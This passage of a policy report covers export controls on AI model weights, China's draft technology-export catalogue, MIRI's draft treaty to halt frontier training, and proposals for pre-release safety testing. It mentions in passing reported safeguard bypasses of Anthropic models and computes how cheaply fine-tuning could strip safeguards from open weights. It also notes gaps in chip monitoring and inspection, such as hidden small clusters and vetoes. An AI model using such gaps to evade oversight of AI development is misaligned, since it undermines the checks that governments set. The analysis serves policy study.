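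Governments can also make exceptions to the exemption for published information. Since 2020, American rules have covered certain computer files for making guns, even after someone posts them online, if a 3D printer or similar machine can use them directly. Model weights are similar in that a machine can run them without anyone reading or understanding them. BIS therefore has a precedent for controlling a published file, though it is unclear whether a court would accept that precedent for weights.

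### The American rule of January 2025

BIS first listed model weights on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, as part of a larger rule on the spread of AI chips. The control number was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. It applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

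10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 2.9 million days, to do that much work. A developer could therefore reach the threshold with about 29,000 such chips running for 100 days. Only a few companies could afford this in early 2025.

The bureau feared that advanced models would help foreign adversaries with military operations, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It required a licence to send the weights almost anywhere, with exceptions for many transfers involving companies from the United States and 18 close allies. It exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks. This exemption barely weakened the rule at first, since no known open-weight model had reached the threshold. The one trained with the most compute, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

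The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, developers of closed models below that level would no longer have needed a licence. This was a sensible way to avoid restricting what anyone could already download, but it also meant that the threshold for American models would have depended on whichever developer in the world was least cautious about publishing.

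Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce it. The Trump administration said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, in its rule on overseas data centres, though many accounts date the end to the 2025 announcement. Most of the opposition had concerned limits on chip sales to other countries, but BIS removed the entry for weights, 4E091, along with them. BIS had never enforced 4E091, so the licence requirement for weights was never tested in practice.

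### The order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Both models were closed, so the order cut off people who used them over the internet. The order is evidence of how far officials would stretch export law, but it didn't test whether that law could be applied to an open-weight release.

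The department appears to have used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it without first changing the public rules. According to Just Security, the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign national.

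Anthropic said that the government was worried about reported ways of getting past the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Khawam reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but neither it nor a payment card establishes nationality. A business customer may also build the model into a product with thousands of users who have no direct contact with Anthropic. To obey the order and still serve Americans, the company would have had to collect identity documents from all these people and distinguish permanent residents from other foreigners.

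Lawyers questioned whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the server. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any "commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had also campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access to chips. If it did need one, its power over remote access to models was doubtful too.

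The government could have replied that the earlier guidance concerned rented computing capacity, whereas an AI model supplies answers, and an answer that explains a controlled process to a foreign user might itself be an export of technology. This argument would justify blocking particular answers more easily than closing a whole service, because most of the service's output is ordinary text and code. The government's power over activities connected with weapons of mass destruction might also apply without any export. But officials would then have to connect the models with such weapons, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the order to the models' hacking capabilities.

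The department withdrew the order in less than four weeks. A Chinese trade bulletin of 6 July, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists the revocation among that week's American measures. The withdrawal left the legal question open. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. That suspicion was hard to answer because other developers couldn't tell from a private letter what Anthropic had done wrong or how to avoid the same treatment.

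The order cut off access immediately, but only because Anthropic still controlled the service. It could not have recalled weights that had already been published.

### China's promotion of open models

Chinese officials began considering similar controls soon after the American order. On 7 July Reuters reported that Beijing might restrict exports of Chinese models, according to FDD. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release.

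The public message the following week was different. On 16 July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The next day President Xi Jinping welcomed the new body at a conference in the city, promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity, and urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

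China has strong reasons to keep its models open. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders estimate leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Chinese chipmakers can also design their hardware around published models. According to an analysis in Lawfare, free weights help Chinese companies gain a foothold abroad, much as subsidised telecoms equipment did twenty years earlier. A WAICO member that builds its public services on a Chinese model would have good reason to object if Beijing stopped publishing the next version.

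Cheung and Wang expected Beijing to reconcile these aims by sorting models into tiers. Developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, was more sceptical, noting that observers had predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 but open releases had continued.

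### The draft catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. An exporter can't send a prohibited technology abroad and needs a licence for a restricted one. China has used the catalogue since 2001 and added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

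The main entry for large models restricts their core technology, including weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

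No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The one trained with the most compute had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four models had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A model can pass one threshold and stay far below the other because of a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text. Training compute is roughly six operations for every parameter in use and every fragment of training text. The name of one Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion in use at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion fragments, an assumption made only for this example, the compute would be

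6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

If all 2.4 trillion parameters were in use, the same training would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times the limit. The parameter test therefore covers large Chinese models that fall below the compute limit. It is also easier to avoid, since a developer can stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and put the remaining effort into better training. The ranking test makes such evasion harder, but the draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings differ. A company may not know whether it needs a licence until it sees how its model compares on release day.

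Separate entries in the draft prohibit the export of models that are offered as services and were trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that models trained on the next category, "important data", are restricted, with exceptions if the data are lawfully public or make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and meet other conditions. These rules apply even if only the weights leave China.

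The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A developer who wants to publish a restricted model for the first time would still need a licence, but the Commerce Ministry promises to grant it automatically as soon as the developer files, according to its answers to reporters in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry also exempts foreign customers' use of restricted models through apps, websites and other online services. Installing such a model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. The ministry offers WAICO members further help with technology exports for training, sharing and joint rule-making.

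| How a foreign user gets the model | American rule of January 2025, never enforced | Chinese draft of October 2026, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |
| Downloads new weights on the day of release | No licence | Developer needs a licence, which the ministry promises automatically |
| Receives the weights privately from the developer | Licence, with exceptions for many allied companies | Licence |
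| Uses an online service while the weights stay at home | No licence for the weights | No licence |

The important difference is how each country treats new releases. Under the American rule, developers could take weights outside the law by publishing them, without anyone's permission. Under the Chinese draft, developers would have to tell the government first, through a procedure that officials could later slow down or turn into a real review. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, and thought the paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with the global cloud companies that host Chinese models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

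The stated purpose is safety, but other parts of the draft fit that purpose better than the entry for large models. The ministry's main example is AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself, which the draft prohibits separately. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. The ministry's plan to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue supports this reading, because a Chinese model that drops out of the world's top ten is less valuable as a commercial secret but keeps any dangerous capabilities it had.

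### Registration, and whether China adopted the draft

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or let a foreign company take control of them. According to JT&N, this applies to companies that license model weights abroad. The registration form also includes a question about exports that involve no contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Registration is mainly meant to give officials information before they settle the final rules, and it is not a licence.

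In the first reported cases, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered smoothly and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said on 22 October (IT之家, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). State media have an interest in presenting the process as painless, and two successful registrations don't show how officials would treat a model that worried them. Still, the report makes it hard to claim that the October announcement ended Chinese open releases.

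The public could comment until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal and said that which technologies and activities exporters must register was unsettled. The thresholds and the promised automatic licences therefore had no legal force at that point, although the duty to register did.

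In October the CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models. "Potential" seems right, because the draft favours publication but also gives the government a point at which to intervene. It may even speed up releases in the short term because, as ChinaTalk notes, developers have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

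### If both countries ended the exemption

If BIS listed the weights of the most capable models again and stopped exempting published weights, as it did for gun files, posting a model on a public page would count as an export with no named recipient. Officials would then have to decide whether to let anyone in the world have the model, including hostile governments and criminals. If they refused, the developer couldn't publish the weights, so the rule would work as a release ban. The developer could still sell access through its own servers unless the government also revived its theory about hosted models.

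China could reach a similar result by making its automatic licence discretionary. Ending the exemption for weights that are already public would achieve little, because foreign users have those files. The change would matter for the next model from Moonshot or Alibaba, and the draft's filing procedure would already require the company to contact the ministry before release.

Joint action would answer one of the better objections to a national rule, that people will download an equally capable model from another country. The best open-weight models of late 2026 come from Chinese and American companies. If both governments refused export licences for their successors, the most capable model that anyone could download might stay near its current level for some time, giving defenders time to repair software. Neither government could do this alone. A refusal by the United States would push users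 towards Chinese models, and China would give up foreign influence it has worked to gain if it refused licences itself.

Even so, the two governments would have to agree on which models to hold back, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A developer could then publish a model with the same abilities without a licence. Officials could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more companies and more harmless models. China's ranking test adjusts automatically, but in the wrong direction for safety, because it releases older models from control as newer ones overtake them.

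Export law also places few limits on what happens inside a country. An American developer could, in theory, offer weights only to people who proved they were citizens or permanent residents. But an American criminal would pass that check, and any recipient could put the file on a foreign website. Posting it there would be illegal, but prosecuting the recipient wouldn't recover the weights.

The two countries' rules wouldn't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing its own model. The French company Mistral publishes open-weight models, and the European Union's export rules contain the same public-domain exemption as the Wassenaar list. American law can sometimes apply to American technology abroad, but Washington would have a weak claim over the weights of a model that a European company trained at home on its own data. All 42 Wassenaar members, including Russia, would have to agree to change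 the shared exemption, and the change still wouldn't bind China.

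## A draft treaty to halt frontier AI and what a worldwide ban would require

A worldwide ban would have to cover the foreign developers and domestic copying that joint American and Chinese export controls would miss. The most fully specified proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a fifteen-article treaty that would stop anyone from training new frontier models. Since a model can't be published unless it has been trained, the treaty would achieve much of what a release ban aims at for future models, but it would do far less about existing ones.

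The draft treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters doubt that anyone could control such a system with present methods, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that the institute's staff are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

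### Limits on training

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits training compute instead. It has three thresholds:

- above 10²² operations, a developer must report the training run in advance and get approval;
- above 10²³ operations, further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal;
- above 10²⁴ operations, any new training run is illegal.

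The highest limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. Developers were already exceeding it when the treaty was drafted. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The authors deliberately set the limit low because better methods will make a model trained at that level more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

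A developer that wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show its code and data to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the developer used only methods from an approved list. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

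### Finding and watching the chips

These limits would have little effect if nobody could tell who was training which models. MIRI concedes in its *Summary* (2026) that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the draft concentrates on hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

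Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the clusters in their territory, and would then update the register every 90 days. The agency would approve transfers of chips, watch the factories that make them and supervise the destruction of broken ones.

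Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would have to show that the owners weren't training new ones. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with present methods needs much more traffic between chips than running a finished model. If no method gave enough assurance, owners would have to switch the chips off.

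The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works at half its top speed for eight-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them then manage about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, which gives

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week;

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

Someone with the largest unregistered cluster the draft allows could reach the reporting limit in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level.

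Large sites are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines. The paper projects that governments would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows up to two years for the smallest, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text. A hidden cluster of 99 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four months. With today's methods the resulting model would be weaker than many that anyone can already download, so this gap would matter little at first but more as training methods improved.

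### Inspections, research and force

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the agency and decide everything by consensus. Any member state could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection. Read literally, this lets China and the United States each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. To make up for this weakness, the draft relies on both powers running their own verification with their intelligence services and on member states offering asylum to whistleblowers.

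The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on decentralised training and better AI chips. Members would have to forbid publishing, teaching or hosting such research. This secrecy raises free-speech questions familiar from nuclear physics and cryptography. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and think a few hundred of them are critical.

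Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

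### Publishing weights under the draft

No article of the draft treaty forbids publishing a model's weights. A developer who got both inspectors' approval to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations could apparently post it online. The inspectors can demand changes before they approve a training run, so they might insist that the developer keep the weights private, but the draft doesn't mention this. The ban on publishing prohibited research might cover weights trained with a forbidden method, but it would not cover weights trained with permitted methods.

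The omission matters more for closed models trained before the treaty. Companies could keep running them, and nothing in the text clearly stops a company from publishing its best model the day after the treaty takes effect. The first article has a general clause against activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. The Council could perhaps stretch it to cover such a release, but it would be unwise to rely on that clause as a release ban.

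For weights that are already public, the authors accept that stopping people from using them is not feasible. The draft only limits further training to 10²³ operations. This would prevent a company from turning an old open-weight model into a much stronger one, but it would not stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards. At six operations per parameter in use and fragment of text, fine-tuning a model that uses 95 billion parameters at a time on 100 million fragments would take

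6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations,

about 175 times less than the level at which a developer must even report the run.

The chip rules would not cover such a model either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips can hold a trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes. The draft lets people own more than twice that many chips without registering them. A criminal group with one ordinary AI server could run the strongest open-weight models of 2026 without breaking the treaty's chip rules.

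The omission is surprising because three of the same authors had stressed the problem a few months earlier. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compared five plans for halting or restricting AI and concluded that most depend on securing models and limiting open release, since the spread of powerful models could make control impossible. The most likely explanation is that the draft treaty assumes an early halt. Its authors judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so those models could stay in circulation. If governments wait until dangerous weights are public, they may also have to control how people run models, and Barnett and colleagues admit that this could extend to consumer computers.

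### Six requirements for a worldwide release ban

Together, the two papers show what a treaty on open weights would need, though neither sets one out. The table compares the six main requirements with what the draft treaty already contains.

| Requirement | What the draft treaty provides | What a release ban would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the covered model | Limits on training compute, which the agency can change | A rule for derivative and distilled models |
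| Participation by every state able to train one | American and Chinese leadership, with rewards for joining and pressure on the rest | Participation by states that only host files |
| Detection of training or release | A chip register, inspections, espionage and whistleblowers | Checks on how developers store weights, and a watch for leaked files |
| Duties on hosts | None for weights | A duty to refuse and remove covered models, in every country |
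| A rule for existing copies | People may keep and run them; further training has a limit | A decision on whether hosting and use stay legal |
| A sanction | National penalties, then sanctions and force between states | A penalty for publication that deters in advance |

Barnett and colleagues rate a limit on open release as technically ready. This makes sense, because a government only has to forbid release. They think protecting weights against theft still needs significant work. There are not yet even working prototypes of models that resist fine-tuning or run only on particular hardware. Governments could therefore ban open release long before developers could reliably keep their weights from leaking.

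A developer who publishes a model wants people to find it, so the authorities would usually learn of a breach of a worldwide release ban within hours, but the damage would already be done. An inspector who finds a secret weapons plant can close it before it produces a weapon, whereas an official who finds a model on a download page can only limit how many more people get it. The authorities would therefore have to monitor developers before they publish, which means knowing who is training large models and where they keep the weights. That requires much of the same oversight as the treaty to halt training, even if the ban itself is more modest.

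Hosts would be a weak point even if every major power joined the ban. Officials in almost 200 legal systems would have the same trouble as American officials with renamed, compressed and fine-tuned copies, and a download page could stay online if even one country tolerated it.

### How a fixed compute limit wears away

Better training methods would weaken the treaty's compute limit just as they would an export threshold, and the gains multiply from year to year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after four years a developer gets

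3⁴ = 81

times as much from each operation. A run just below 10²⁴ operations would then match one that used to take 8.1 × 10²⁵, about twice what Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the factor is

6⁴ = 1,296,

and a run just below the limit matches one that used to take 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is 13 times the threshold in the American export rule.

The agency could lower the limit to keep up. To hold ability constant for four years at threefold yearly progress, it would have to cut the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can do in nine days. At sixfold progress, it would have to cut the limit to 7.7 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 can do in nine days. The limit on unregistered chips would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to a fifth of one after four years of threefold progress. MIRI's summary puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity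 of most consumer PC hardware, so the agency would then have to register some home computers.

Estimates of the real rate differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three figures of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. One of them, from Epoch AI, uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and got higher estimates, though broadly consistent with earlier work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought this was an overestimate. Some of the saving may come from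 training on the outputs of stronger models, a source that would run out if nobody trained stronger models.

These numbers are all uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. A ban on research would then have a harder time stopping it, because companies can improve their data without publishing anything that looks like a discovery. The draft's list of approved methods covers data preparation, but only for training runs above the reporting limit.

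Algorithmic progress may be much slower for small training runs than for large ones, which favours the treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with a gain at very small scales that could be only 20-fold, or about 35 per cent a year. In *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the MIT FutureTech researchers explain that most of the gains came from innovations that help more as training runs grow. If that remains true, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective over time. However, the small runs they measured used about 10¹⁶ operations, a hundred-millionth of the treaty's limit, so it is unclear how much this effect would slow progress at the scales the treaty allows.

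Sixfold progress is well within the range of these estimates, so a fixed limit probably can't correspond to the same level of danger for more than two or three years. This is the authors' main reason for restricting research as well as computing. They add that a single invention can bring faster progress than the average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. A release ban without limits on research would have to keep lowering its threshold or define the covered models by what they can do.

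### One state outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore agree with their critics that a halt has to cover everyone. They reply that the two countries together could bring in almost every other state, because members could own AI chips and outsiders couldn't buy them.

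The reply is fairly convincing for training, because a country needs tens of thousands of chips to build a frontier model and a handful of companies control the supply. It becomes less convincing as other supply chains grow, and the authors acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which suggests that existing controls let many chips through.

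The argument is much less convincing for weights. A state outside the agreement wouldn't need chips to defeat a release ban, since it could host weights that someone else had stolen or leaked. Neither denying it hardware nor launching a missile strike would take the file offline. The draft's clause on force covers attempts to develop or deploy superintelligence, so it is doubtful that members could invoke it against a country for hosting the weights.

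The threat of force is also least credible against the United States and China, where it would matter most. The paper cites air strikes on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centres and expect the promise of no retaliation to hold. Instead, a shared belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, would keep them in the agreement. A release ban aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons would not have that support, because a government may think it can cope with such dangers better than its rivals can.

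### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

Tracking chips, reading training code and interviewing scientists would give governments tools they could abuse, as Scher and colleagues admit. They answer that states already inspect private businesses closely. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals without an inspector present. Owners would keep their chips, and the 16-chip limit would leave hobbyists unaffected. This defence is reasonable for the treaty as it would first take effect, but if training keeps getting more efficient, the limit will have to fall towards the computing power of a home computer. Scher and colleagues call monitoring consumer machines morally undesirable and offer the ban on research as the way to avoid it, so their plan would protect computer owners' privacy partly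 by monitoring researchers.

They argue that power would be even more concentrated without a treaty, because they expect a private company would build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Readers who share that expectation have good reason to prefer the treaty, but those who think superintelligence is distant or impossible would see only the costs, including a council in which only two governments hold vetoes.

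The halt would also protect the companies that are ahead today. They could keep selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while no newcomer could legally train a rival of the same size. Open-weight models that are already public would be the main check on that advantage, since anyone could keep running them. Adding a release ban to the treaty would not affect those copies, but it would stop companies from releasing newer ones, so the best freely available model would fall behind the best one for sale and stay behind.

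The authors don't deny that a halt would cost the world useful technology and the United States its lead. They reply that people would keep today's models, that research on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain legal, and that no other field accepts a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Their argument depends mostly on that last claim. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower, and an opinion survey can't show who is right. Supporters of a release ban need less agreement about extinction because they ask for a smaller sacrifice, but must still show that the danger of publication outweighs the benefits of cheaper models, privacy and independent research.

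### Counting chips and counting files

Scher and colleagues cite an older treaty as precedent for nearly every article of their draft, and the comparison works well for hardware. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Chips suit this method because they come from a few factories and have serial numbers, and an inspector can compare a register with sales records and the racks in a building.

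Model weights are files with no serial numbers, and copying them doesn't require a factory. An inspector who watches a developer delete its weights can't tell whether someone has kept another copy. Even an honest government couldn't declare how many copies its citizens held. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear weapons because small plants can make them from ordinary industrial ingredients. But each batch takes new ingredients and work and is used up in attacks, while a model can be reused without becoming less effective.

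Nuclear control also survives leaks of information, which control of weights would not. Someone with a stolen bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make. Training a frontier model is similarly hard, but someone who steals the weights can skip that work and needs only a server to run the model.

The states that have nuclear weapons also promise in the nuclear treaty not to transfer them to anyone, which resembles a release ban. That promise has held up fairly well, largely because those states have their own reasons to keep the weapons to themselves. Companies that sell access to closed models have a similar reason to guard their weights. But a release ban would have to restrain the developers that gain customers or influence by publishing, and the governments that back them.

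Even the nuclear record is mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired weapons, and North Korea withdrew and tested them despite sanctions. The treaty's drafters accept that their own treaty could not survive failures like these, because they believe that one superintelligence anywhere would defeat its purpose. A ban on publication could not survive many failures either, because a single developer who publishes a model gives it to everyone, whereas a new nuclear state usually keeps its weapons.

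Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, including a more limited one on open weights, in which the United States would work with China on standards for publishing and evaluating models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A developer would apply these standards while it still held the only copy of a model, so nobody would have to count files.

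## Proposals for worldwide safety tests before release

Testing models before release is the main alternative to banning open weights. In the statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei denied wanting a ban and asked for such tests instead. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developers and users intend. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

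Amodei argued that people should test whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones rather than assume the answer. He also thought testing had to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He considered this possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. He did not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

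### A voluntary American programme that leaves out open models

The United States has had a voluntary testing programme since June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark for which models qualify, and the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, who had lobbied against the earlier drafts, wrote that the order should apply only to models with a step-change in cyber abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

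On 4 August, officials told AI companies at a closed White House meeting that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to government safety tests. *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing* (Fung, 2026) credits the report to Bloomberg, while *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) gives a fuller account based on people familiar with the matter. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models. Xinhua, relaying American press reports, says exempt models might still face a review later if their abilities jumped. The White House had no plans to publish the testing framework, so outsiders can't easily check whether the exemption still applies.

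The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because a developer can correct a closed model after release but can't recall an open one. It makes more sense as a judgement about who would cooperate. Moonshot was never likely to volunteer its next model to the NSA, and the administration wanted to encourage American open models. Still, the programme was built to identify the next model like Mythos, and its testers would learn nothing in advance about the first open-weight model with the same abilities.

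### Bills in Congress and a bargain over antitrust law

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than its training compute, and includes any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. This would cover an open-weight model that refuses dangerous requests at release but would answer them after fine-tuning.

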